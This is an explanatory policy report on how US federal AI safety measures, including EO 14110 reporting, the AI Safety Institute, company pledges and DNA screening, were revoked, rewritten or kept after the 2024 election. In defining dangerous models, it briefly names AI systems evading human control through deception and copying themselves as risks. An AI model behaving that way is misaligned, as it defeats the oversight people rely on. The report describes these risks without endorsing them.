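# Federal AI safety policy in the United States after the 2024 election: what ended, what was rewritten and what stayed in place

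## Federal AI safety work in November 2024 and its legal basis

Federal AI safety policy consists of the orders, standards, tests and agreements the government uses to try to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as help with making biological weapons, automated hacking, or systems that escape human control. When Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, most of this work was less than two years old, and Congress had written little of it. President Joe Biden had set up most of it through an executive order, a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. Trump had promised in his campaign platform to repeal that order, as NOTUS noted in *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

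The repeal did not determine what happened to the rest of the work. Some of it rested on statutes, some on a budget line or a cabinet secretary's decision, and some only on a company's voluntary commitment. A new president can undo a few of these quickly, but others require an act of Congress.

### Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (EO 14110) on 30 October 2023. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. Much of the order dealt with civil rights, workers, competition and the government's own use of AI. Its main safety provision, section 4.2, extended beyond federal agencies to the companies that build AI models.

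In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. A company had to report its current and planned training runs, the protections around them, and the results of its red-team tests. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numerical values inside a model that determine what it produces) and how it guarded them against theft. Any person or organization that owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

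The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets, and evading human control through deception. Models with safeguards still met the definition, so a model that could explain how to make a pathogen counted even if its developer had trained it to refuse.

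Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order based its reporting duty on the amount of computation used in training. Under section 4.2(b), the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, with more than 10^23. These thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, defined the technical conditions for reporting. The Secretary was then to keep those conditions up to date.

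An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The order counts both floating-point operations, which use numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, and integer operations, which use whole numbers, so changing the number format would not have exempted a developer. A common rule of thumb for estimating the operations needed to train a language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens would need roughly 10^26 operations. For clusters, the order set the threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At that maximum speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days,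 to reach the threshold for general models. In practice, training runs well below the theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

The threshold for specialised biological models is a thousand times lower. The order gives no reason, but these models are far smaller than general language models, and a single threshold of 10^26 would presumably have excluded them all.

Computation is a useful trigger because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins. But training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The instruction to keep updating the figures partly addressed this problem.

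The order defines red-teaming as structured testing for flaws in an AI system, usually in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Testers act as adversaries, trying to get the model to produce harmful output or behave in ways its makers did not foresee. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for dangers the order listed, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

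In that interim period, a company had to disclose tests it "has conducted", so on a plain reading, a company that had conducted none had nothing to disclose. Section 4.2 gave the government early information, since companies also had to report planned training runs. It did not require companies to get a licence or any other approval, and it gave the government no power to block a release.

Biden relied for legal authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct parts of private industry for the national defence. Critics thought this a stretch. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argued that the Act defines national defence too narrowly to support a regulatory power over AI, and that earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. The argument has some force, because regulating AI does not address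 a shortage of goods such as steel or ventilators. But the Act also lets the government collect information from industry, and a duty to report is much closer to that power than a licensing scheme would have been.

Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose regulations on foreign customers of American cloud-computing providers. The providers would have to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, and make their foreign resellers check who their customers were. The authority came from a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, together with a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. By election day Commerce had proposed rules on the cloud providers and on regular reporting by model developers, but had finalized neither.

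Section 4 also assigned work to the government itself. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely. The Department of Energy was to build tools to determine whether a model's output amounted to a nuclear, chemical or biological threat. Regulators of critical infrastructure had to assess every year how AI might make their sectors more vulnerable.

### The AI Safety Institute

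Two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would do much of the department's work under the order. AISI would be part of NIST and lead the government's efforts on AI safety, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models" (Department of Commerce, 2023). It would also help develop standards for safety and testing, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content, and give researchers environments in which to test for emerging risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was attending the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at the time, and AISI was to work with the UK's own institute. The next day, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium that would develop evaluation methods with AISI.

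Raimondo later chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director and Elham Tabassi as its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute's strategic vision, which NIST published in 2024, started from the principles that the benefits of AI depend on its safety and that safety depends on science. The institute was the federal government's main body for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), but it stayed small. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that it had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, some recruited from places such as Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That was less than one per cent of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

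Commerce set up AISI at Biden's direction to carry out duties that the executive order gave to Commerce. People commonly said that the order had created the institute, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, pointed out in *Trump promised to repeal Biden's AI executive order* that the institute grew out of the order without being listed in it. NIST also described a looser connection, writing that the institute had followed the order and that NIST had established it at Biden's direction. Many people missed that repealing the order would therefore remove the institute's assignments but not abolish the institute. Fortune (2025) reported this when the repeal came, and also described planned staff cuts at NIST that threatened to end the institute anyway.

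Congress had not authorised AISI, but it had given it money. The spending law for fiscal year 2024 included up to $10 million to establish the institute, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-of-Its-Kind Funding*. Two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, welcomed the money, Ripon Advance reported. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) argued that Congress had neither created the institute nor ever appropriated any funds for it. It was right that Congress had not created the institute, but its claim about funding is hard to reconcile with the spending law, unless "up to $10 million" is read as permission for NIST to spend rather than as a separate appropriation. The article also raised the concern that an agency whose loudest advocates were AI companies would end up serving them,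 which applies regardless of how the institute was funded.

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to write the AI Safety Institute into law before the end of the year, according to Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024). In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte had already tried to establish and fund the institute through an appropriations bill, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute by election day.

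AISI's best-known achievement was a pair of testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set out a framework for the institute to receive the company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. AISI and the companies would jointly research how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. AISI also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

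This kind of testing, in which an outside body examines a model before its public release, is called pre-deployment evaluation. The order's reporting duty would have given the government the companies' own red-team results. The agreements let government staff run their own tests, which is much more useful because a developer has obvious reasons to choose easy tests or interpret the results favorably. But companies took part by choice. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, and NIST's announcement mentioned no power to delay a release if a test went badly.

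In a national security memorandum of October 2024, two weeks before the election, Biden also made AISI the government's primary contact for voluntary testing of frontier models. The Center for AI Policy, in *It’s Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*, observed that the institute had taken on these responsibilities while it still lacked resources and formal authorisation.

### Company pledges and voluntary standards

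The testing agreements built on promises companies had made a year earlier, before there was an executive order. At the White House on 21 July 2023, Biden secured eight commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented these as a step toward an executive order and legislation. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

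The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text, is more specific than the press coverage suggested. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release within scope, with significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, control of physical systems, and a model's ability to copy itself. They would share information on dangerous capabilities with each other and governments, restrict access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed it, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They would publish reports on new models that included safety evaluations. The remaining pledges were to mark AI-generated audio and images, research societal harms such as bias, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

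The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any on the market in the summer of 2023, so they did not cover existing systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nothing in the text tied them to Biden's term, so on paper a change of president did not release anyone. But the text did not provide for penalties or inspections, and each company would largely judge for itself whether it had done enough.

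NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set up responsibilities), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure (test for that harm) and manage (act on the results). The framework appeared six months before the companies' commitments, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) points out, and the companies cited it in their pledges as an example of shared standards. Biden's order later told NIST to write a companion to it for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Unlike AISI, the framework had a basis in statute.

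### How each legal form can be undone

The simplest case is an executive order, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry describes as a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch. The next president can withdraw it by signing another. A president can also revoke only part of an order. In June 2025, Trump amended a Biden order on cybersecurity by striking particular subsections and leaving others in force (Federal Register, 2025). Revoking an order does not undo what agencies have already done under it. Guidance that NIST has published remains published, and an office that a department has opened stays open until someone closes it.

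A national security memorandum is also a presidential instruction, so a successor can replace it just as easily. These memoranda often cover classified matters, so a new administration may prefer to review them one at a time. Trump ordered his national security adviser to review each of Biden's by 6 March 2025, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025).

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, including one on the use of AI in March 2024. The OMB director can rescind or rewrite such a memorandum without public comment or action by Congress. If a statute requires OMB to give guidance on a subject, however, OMB can change the content, even drastically, but cannot lawfully leave agencies without any guidance.

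Rules that bind private parties are harder to make, and harder to repeal once final. An agency first publishes a proposed rule and invites comments. A proposed rule has no legal force, and a new administration can withdraw it or take no further action on it. To repeal a final rule, the agency normally has to go through proposal and comment again and give reasons that will survive a court challenge, which commonly takes a year or more. Congress can cancel a recent final rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act, with simple majorities in both chambers and the president's signature. Commerce had finalised neither of its rules under section 4.2, so the reporting regime lacked the protection of a final rule.

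Statutes are the most durable legal basis because only Congress can repeal them, subject to the president's signature or veto. Two bear directly on AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021, near the end of Trump's first term, as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passed over his veto. It set up a federal programme to coordinate AI research and directed NIST to develop the voluntary risk management framework that was released in 2023. Biden's executive order, EO 14110, took its definition of AI from the Act. The U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, printed the order as a note beneath the Act's text. A later copy of the same section still shows the Act in force but describes the order in the past tense.

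The other statute, the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, became law as part of a later defence bill and covers the government's own use of AI. It requires agencies to keep inventories of how they use AI and OMB to give them guidance. A president who disliked either law could ask Congress for less money, leave posts empty or do the minimum, but a successor or a court could still enforce the duties.

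Appropriations are also statutes, but most of them expire. Congress usually provides money for one fiscal year, and the first year for which it funded AISI ended on 30 September 2024. Congress can end a programme by not renewing its appropriation. During the fiscal year, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts the president's ability to withhold money that Congress has provided.

Voluntary agreements and pledges last as long as the parties want them to. A company can stop sending models, and the government can stop testing them. But a president can't revoke a company's promise the way he or she can revoke an executive order. If a developer finds government testing useful, or good for its reputation, the arrangement can continue after the administration that negotiated it leaves office.

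The two AI statutes placed no duties on private developers and did not mention AISI. The parts of federal policy that Trump could not revoke alone concerned research, voluntary standards and the government's own use of AI. A president, a cabinet secretary or the companies themselves could undo almost everything aimed at the most powerful models.

| Programme in November 2024 | Legal basis | What it would take to end it |
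|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs, red-team results and computing clusters | EO 14110, citing the Defense Production Act; proposed rule | The president revokes the order; Commerce withdraws or abandons the rule |
| Reports by cloud providers on foreign customers | EO 14110, citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act; proposed rule | The president revokes the order; Commerce withdraws or abandons the rule |
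| AISI as an office | Commerce Department decision; appropriation for fiscal 2024; no authorising statute | The Commerce Secretary closes or reshapes it, or Congress stops funding it |
| AISI's role as primary contact for voluntary testing | National security memorandum of October 2024 | The president replaces the memorandum |
| Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Non-binding memoranda of understanding | Either side stops taking part |
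| White House commitments of July 2023 | Public pledges by companies | A company drops its pledge, or regulations on the same issues take over |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary NIST guidance under the 2020 Act | NIST can rewrite the text; only Congress can remove the duty to have a framework |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | OMB memorandum of March 2024 | OMB issues a replacement |
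| Inventories of agencies' AI uses | Advancing American AI Act of 2022 | Congress repeals or amends the Act |
| Coordination of federal AI research | National AI Initiative Act of 2020 | Congress repeals or amends the Act |

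## The transition and the first week of the new administration, November 2024 to January 2025

Four months before the election, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal EO 14110. Party officials approved the platform on 8 July 2024 and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Its chapter on the economy has two sentences on AI, between passages on cryptocurrency and space. In them, the Republican Party (2024) described Biden's order as a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". It did not explain what that would involve.

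### The arguments over repeal

Many in the technology industry said the order hindered innovation. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order made officials create complex new burdens on small businesses and risked giving up America's lead over China. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz had objected to regulating "math, FLOPs and R&D", a reference to the computation thresholds, and said his firm would support candidates who shared its view.

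Szabo's point about small businesses is a weak objection to the reporting duty in section 4.2, because a training run of 10^26 operations costs far more than a small business could pay. It is a stronger objection to other parts of the order. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 the order had led to guidance on the government's own high-risk uses of AI and to a final rule that applied non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes. Such rules can affect small suppliers as well as large ones.

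The complaint about left-wing ideas also fits the order's provisions on civil rights and discrimination, but it is hard to see how it applies to section 4.2, which dealt with weapons, hacking and loss of human control. Ami Fields-Meyer, a former White House adviser who worked on the order, told TIME that every American should be concerned if Trump's campaign regarded national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas.

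In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer argued that Biden had taken too much authority for himself in a 110-page order, and that this had politicised AI policy and derailed bipartisan work in Congress. Fields-Meyer disagreed with him about the order's merits, but both thought that only federal legislation would make AI policy stable. Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it, but according to TIME, none was likely to become law soon.

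Defenders of the order feared losing its protections before they had time to work. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the order one of the decade's biggest achievements in AI policy and said that scrapping it would feel like "going back to ground zero". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the order was in line with what other countries were doing. TIME also cited a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to racing for extremely powerful AI. The poll is weak evidence of support for the order, because the question as TIME reported it did not mention the order and few people would say they oppose a careful approach.

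TIME suggested that repeal might matter less than both sides assumed, because most of the leading AI companies had agreed at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to share safety-test information with governments voluntarily. The government might therefore still receive some information even if the law no longer required companies to share it.

### Biden's last additions and the data-centre order

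Biden continued to issue AI policy in the last days of his term, expanding controls on exports of advanced AI chips and signing a cybersecurity order that promoted the use of AI to defend the nation's networks. PYMNTS's *This Week in AI* noted that Trump left both unchanged in his first week. He also left in place Executive Order 14141, on data centres, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025.

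EO 14141 directed the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where private companies could build data centres for training frontier models. The departments had until 30 June 2025 to choose among the companies' proposals. Construction would ideally start by 1 January 2026, with the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay all costs, including environmental reviews and rent at market value, and would have to obtain enough new clean power to match each data centre's electricity use hour by hour.

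The order also contained safety conditions, although news reports that week concentrated on land and energy. Section 4(h) of the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) required companies running these data centres to sign a memorandum of understanding with the Commerce Department, acting through AISI. The memorandum would provide for joint research and evaluations of the models they developed, ran or stored at the site, to assess national security and other significant risks. It would have been mandatory for any company building on federal land, unlike the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntarily.

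AISI was also to help pick the security standards that would protect model weights at the sites, and to write security guidelines for training and operating frontier models. It was to evaluate the security implications of any publicly available model it considered globally significant, even if the model had no connection to federal land.

Trump did not include EO 14141, Biden's data-centre order of 14 January, among the orders he revoked on 20 January. The omission was probably deliberate, because his list included an order that Biden had signed on 16 January. On 21 January Trump announced Stargate, a private venture led by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres and other AI infrastructure. He promised emergency declarations to help the companies generate electricity at their own sites (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial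 Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*). *Trump Announces Billion-Dollar Strategic AI Investment* (Government Technology, 2025) reports that when a reporter asked whether he would rescind Biden's data-centre order, he said he wouldn't, because it sounded like "something that I would like". *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) also quotes him as wanting federal land opened up for data centres.

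Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, suggested that Trump may have left the order in place because he wanted the industry to grow. But the reporter had asked only about federal land, so Trump's answer is not evidence that he approved of compulsory testing agreements or knew the order contained them.

Analysts disagreed about the order's prospects. The law firm Foley & Lardner predicted before the inauguration that Trump would revoke the order or his cabinet would promptly ignore it, leaving it with no practical impact. In *The New Administration Takes Immediate Executive Action on Federal Technology*, written for government contractors, GovWin IQ expected the leasing of federal land to continue. Joseph Majkut of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought Trump would probably relax the clean-energy requirements.

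Trump revoked the whole order six months later, on 23 July 2025, through Executive Order 14318. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the U.S. Code, gives both dates in its notes. The condition that companies sign testing agreements lapsed with the order, as did the work it had assigned to AISI.

### Executive Order 14148, 20 January 2025

Trump revoked EO 14110 in *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), a general order about his predecessor's policies. In section 1, he gave reasons concerning diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but did not mention AI.

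Section 2 lists 78 presidential orders and memoranda, a total that Trump gave in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. EO 14110 is the fifty-ninth, item (ggg), between an order that ended COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The entry contains only the order's number, date and title, so Trump removed the main legal basis of Biden's AI safety policy without making any argument about AI safety.

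Section 3(a) required agency heads to stop carrying out what Trump called unlawful diversity policies. Section 3(b), the important clause for AI, required the directors of two White House offices, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, to review everything the government had done under the listed orders and take steps to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate". They also had 45 days to propose further Biden orders for repeal, so Trump could still repeal an order he had left off the first list. Section 3(c) gave the national security adviser the same deadline to review Biden's national security memoranda, including the one on AISI's role in voluntary testing.

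Section 4 of EO 14148 contains the legal limits that presidents attach to most executive orders. The order did not affect any authority that a statute gave to a department, officials had to carry it out within existing law and budgets, and it gave nobody a right to sue over it.

### Executive Order 14179, 23 January 2025

Three days later Trump signed an order devoted to AI, Executive Order 14179 (EO 14179). Section 2(ggg) of EO 14148 had already revoked EO 14110, according to the U.S. Code notes, and section 5 of EO 14179 also describes EO 14110 as already revoked. People often attribute the revocation to EO 14179 instead, as Trump did that December in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The mistake is understandable because section 1 describes the order as revoking "certain existing AI policies and directives", though no clause in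 it revokes anything by name.

In section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Section 2 made it government policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, a phrase from the Republican platform, as well as the economy and national security. The word "safe" appears in the order only in the title of Biden's executive order. Section 3 used the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 to define AI, as Biden had done.

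Section 4 gave three officials 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to write an action plan for achieving AI dominance. They were the president's assistant for science and technology, his national security adviser, and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, a new post held by the investor David Sacks.

Section 5(a) required the same three officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under EO 14110. This moved the AI part of the review Trump had ordered on 20 January to specialists in technology and security. They had to identify any action that was inconsistent with the new policy or might obstruct it. The responsible agency would then suspend, revise or rescind the action, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If it could not finish immediately, it had to grant all exemptions available under the existing rules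 until it did.

This test is broad, since someone could see almost any requirement as an obstacle to dominance. But officials also had to apply it to each action separately. A guide that helped American companies sell their products could pass even though it had originated with Biden's order. Section 5(a) required the officials to start at once but set no deadline for finishing.

Section 5(b) gave OMB 60 days, until 24 March 2025, to revise M-24-10 (on how agencies used AI) and M-24-18 (on how they bought it). Trump ordered OMB to revise the memoranda rather than simply withdraw them, which fits the duty under the Advancing American AI Act to give agencies guidance. OMB issued the new versions in April.

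### How much of EO 14110 agencies had carried out

The effect of revoking an executive order depends partly on how much of it agencies have already finished. No reliable final count exists of the requirements agencies completed under EO 14110. The best evidence comes from scholars at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), who tracked the order line by line. Their *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* divides it into 150 distinct requirements.

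The White House published a progress report on 29 January 2024, three months after Biden signed the order. MeriTalk reported that the White House listed nearly 30 directives as complete, including three that agencies had finished early and seven that had no specific deadline. The White House claimed 21 completed requirements for the order's first stage. Using public information, Stanford HAI could verify that agencies had fully implemented, or made substantial progress on, 19 of them. Because "substantial progress" can fall short of completion, the number that agencies had finished could have been lower.

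Stanford HAI last updated the implementation status in its tracker on 18 June 2024 and discontinued the tracker after the order was revoked. Many of the order's deadlines fell between those dates. Longterm Wiki's *GAO* provides second-hand evidence for a few more items by summarising an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The auditors examined 13 management and hiring requirements due by March 2024 and found that agencies had met them all.

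Even a complete count would need careful interpretation because the requirements differed so much. Some were single tasks, such as writing a report, that an agency could finish before a new president arrived. Others were continuing duties that a president could stop at any time, such as the requirement that companies report their safety tests.

### What revocation did in law

Revoking EO 14110 ended its instructions to agencies from 20 January 2025. The actions agencies had already taken under it remained in effect until someone changed them, so section 5(a) of EO 14179 was necessary.

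The duty to report safety tests ended at once because Commerce had never finalised the regulation that could have preserved it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, and Commerce might have tried to finish its proposed rule under the Act, but it no longer had instructions to do so. After 23 January, it had instructions to look for obstacles to AI dominance. Neither of Trump's orders specifically told Commerce to return or destroy information it had already collected.

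Bloomberg's report in Government Technology correctly described the revocation as immediately halting key requirements on developers. Companies could still share test results voluntarily, as they had promised to in Seoul, but the government could no longer require them to. This matters most when a developer has made no such promise or has bad results to hide.

In July 2024, NIST published a guide to generative AI that Biden had ordered as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The guide remained available after Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and companies could use it as before because it had always been voluntary.

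The guide was still vulnerable because NIST had written it under EO 14110, which put it within the section 5(a) review. NIST could revise or remove a voluntary guide quickly once someone decided to. The health rule on discrimination was better protected because it was a final rule.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) lost its assignments under EO 14110 but continued to exist as a Commerce Department office, and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place. At the end of Trump's first week, it still had work under two of Biden's other presidential documents: the October 2024 memorandum on national security, which was under review, and the data-centre order, which Trump had just praised.

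Lawfare overstated the change to AISI when it introduced Frazier's article by saying that Trump had reversed Biden's creation of infrastructure for testing frontier models. The institute had lost much of its political support, but it still existed. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and changed its mission.

### Predictions in the first week

Most lawyers and analysts expected the new administration to regulate AI less. Frazier predicted on 21 January that any replacement order would probably leave out safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias. EO 14179, issued two days later, contained none of these and no safety-testing requirement. Mintz's *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025) described the week's actions as the foundation of a new deregulatory approach. That was a fair reading of Trump's intentions, though Biden had left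 few binding federal rules on AI developers to remove.

Other commentary focused on what Trump had left in place. The law firm Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI* said that Biden's final-week actions "appear to remain intact". Chuang's *Trump 2.0 charts new course for US AI policy*, a commentary in the technology newspaper Digitimes, described Trump as keeping the data-centre and cybersecurity orders. That was true that week, but he had only delayed a decision on them. The Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, urged him to think carefully before cutting the data-centre order, mainly because of the energy capacity it would add.

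Technology executives at the World Economic Forum in Davos were cautiously optimistic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the administration was getting advice from people who understood the most advanced work. Sarah Friar of OpenAI and Ruth Porat of Alphabet, Google's parent company, welcomed the administration's support for investment. In the remarks Bloomberg quoted, none of them praised the end of the reporting duty.

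Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, predicted "short-term gain but long-term pain". He thought a lower risk of regulation would bring more investment, but that the guardrails had helped keep companies from building unsafe products. The government might now leave companies to judge for themselves what was safe. John Villasenor of the University of California, Los Angeles, also expected a more hands-off policy, which he contrasted with Biden's "fear-based" narrative, but warned that it was still early. Bloomberg's reporters thought much might depend on Elon Musk, who was advising Trump and owned an AI company but had repeatedly warned that uncontrolled AI could threaten human existence.

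Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI policy under Biden, called the repeal short-sighted. She said she was still waiting for the new White House to explain its larger strategy, which Trump's advisers had until July to write.

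## Reporting, biosecurity and export measures under review, 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration inherited five main security measures from Biden. By December 2026 it had formally replaced two of them, the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and the national security memorandum on AI. It had stopped enforcing a third, the limits on exports of AI chips and model weights, but apparently never repealed it. A proposed rule on company reports and an advisory board at the Department of Homeland Security lapsed. When an agency repeals a measure, companies know it no longer applies and Congress or a court can examine the agency's reasons, but a lapse often leaves no document to examine.

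### The proposed reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024. The rule would have required companies to report to BIS every quarter under EO 14110 if they had trained a model above the order's computation threshold, or planned to train one within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had the same duty. BIS would then have sent each company questions on the subjects listed in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies.

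The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election. BIS never issued a final rule after Trump revoked the order, and it does not appear to have published a notice withdrawing the proposal.

The administration also did not publish its reasons for abandoning this rule. Its general complaint was that Biden's order hindered innovation, but answering quarterly questions would have cost very little compared with a training run of that size. A better objection is that computation is a crude guide to danger and that a report does not make a model safer. But the rule would have given officials up to six months' notice of a large training run. They now depend on companies voluntarily sharing models before release and on what companies disclose under newer state laws.

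### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Laboratories buy DNA from companies that build it from a sequence the customer sends in. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can reconstruct viruses from such DNA, so many suppliers voluntarily check who is ordering and compare each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. AI has made this check more important, because an attacker who can learn a procedure from a chatbot still has to obtain the material. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

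Biden's order led to a framework that made screening a condition of federal research money. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), gave funding agencies 180 days to require grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the condition also applied to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The framework relied largely on suppliers to attest to their own compliance.

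OSTP's framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening stayed in place after Trump revoked EO 14110 because OSTP had already issued it. On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted screening to be comprehensive and verifiable, not less strict. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 also supported screening as a condition of federal funding.

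The deadline passed on 3 August 2025 without a new framework, and for the next fifteen months it was unclear what researchers and suppliers had to do. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the funding requirements as "countermanded" by the May order. But Trump had ordered the framework revised or replaced, not repealed, and the health department's page promised a new one without saying that the old one had ended. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained to OSTP that more than 400 days had gone by and asked whether a replacement existed.

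Meanwhile, the deadlines in the existing standards still applied. Ram (2026) explained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from 13 October 2026, suppliers were to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. This change is important because AI design tools can propose a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on applying the new standard.

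The delay is hard to blame on political opposition. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found that both parties supported screening on national security grounds and that industry wanted the requirements written into law, a rare combination. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such requirements, S. 3741, on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to make DNA suppliers screen both their orders and their customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to act that session.

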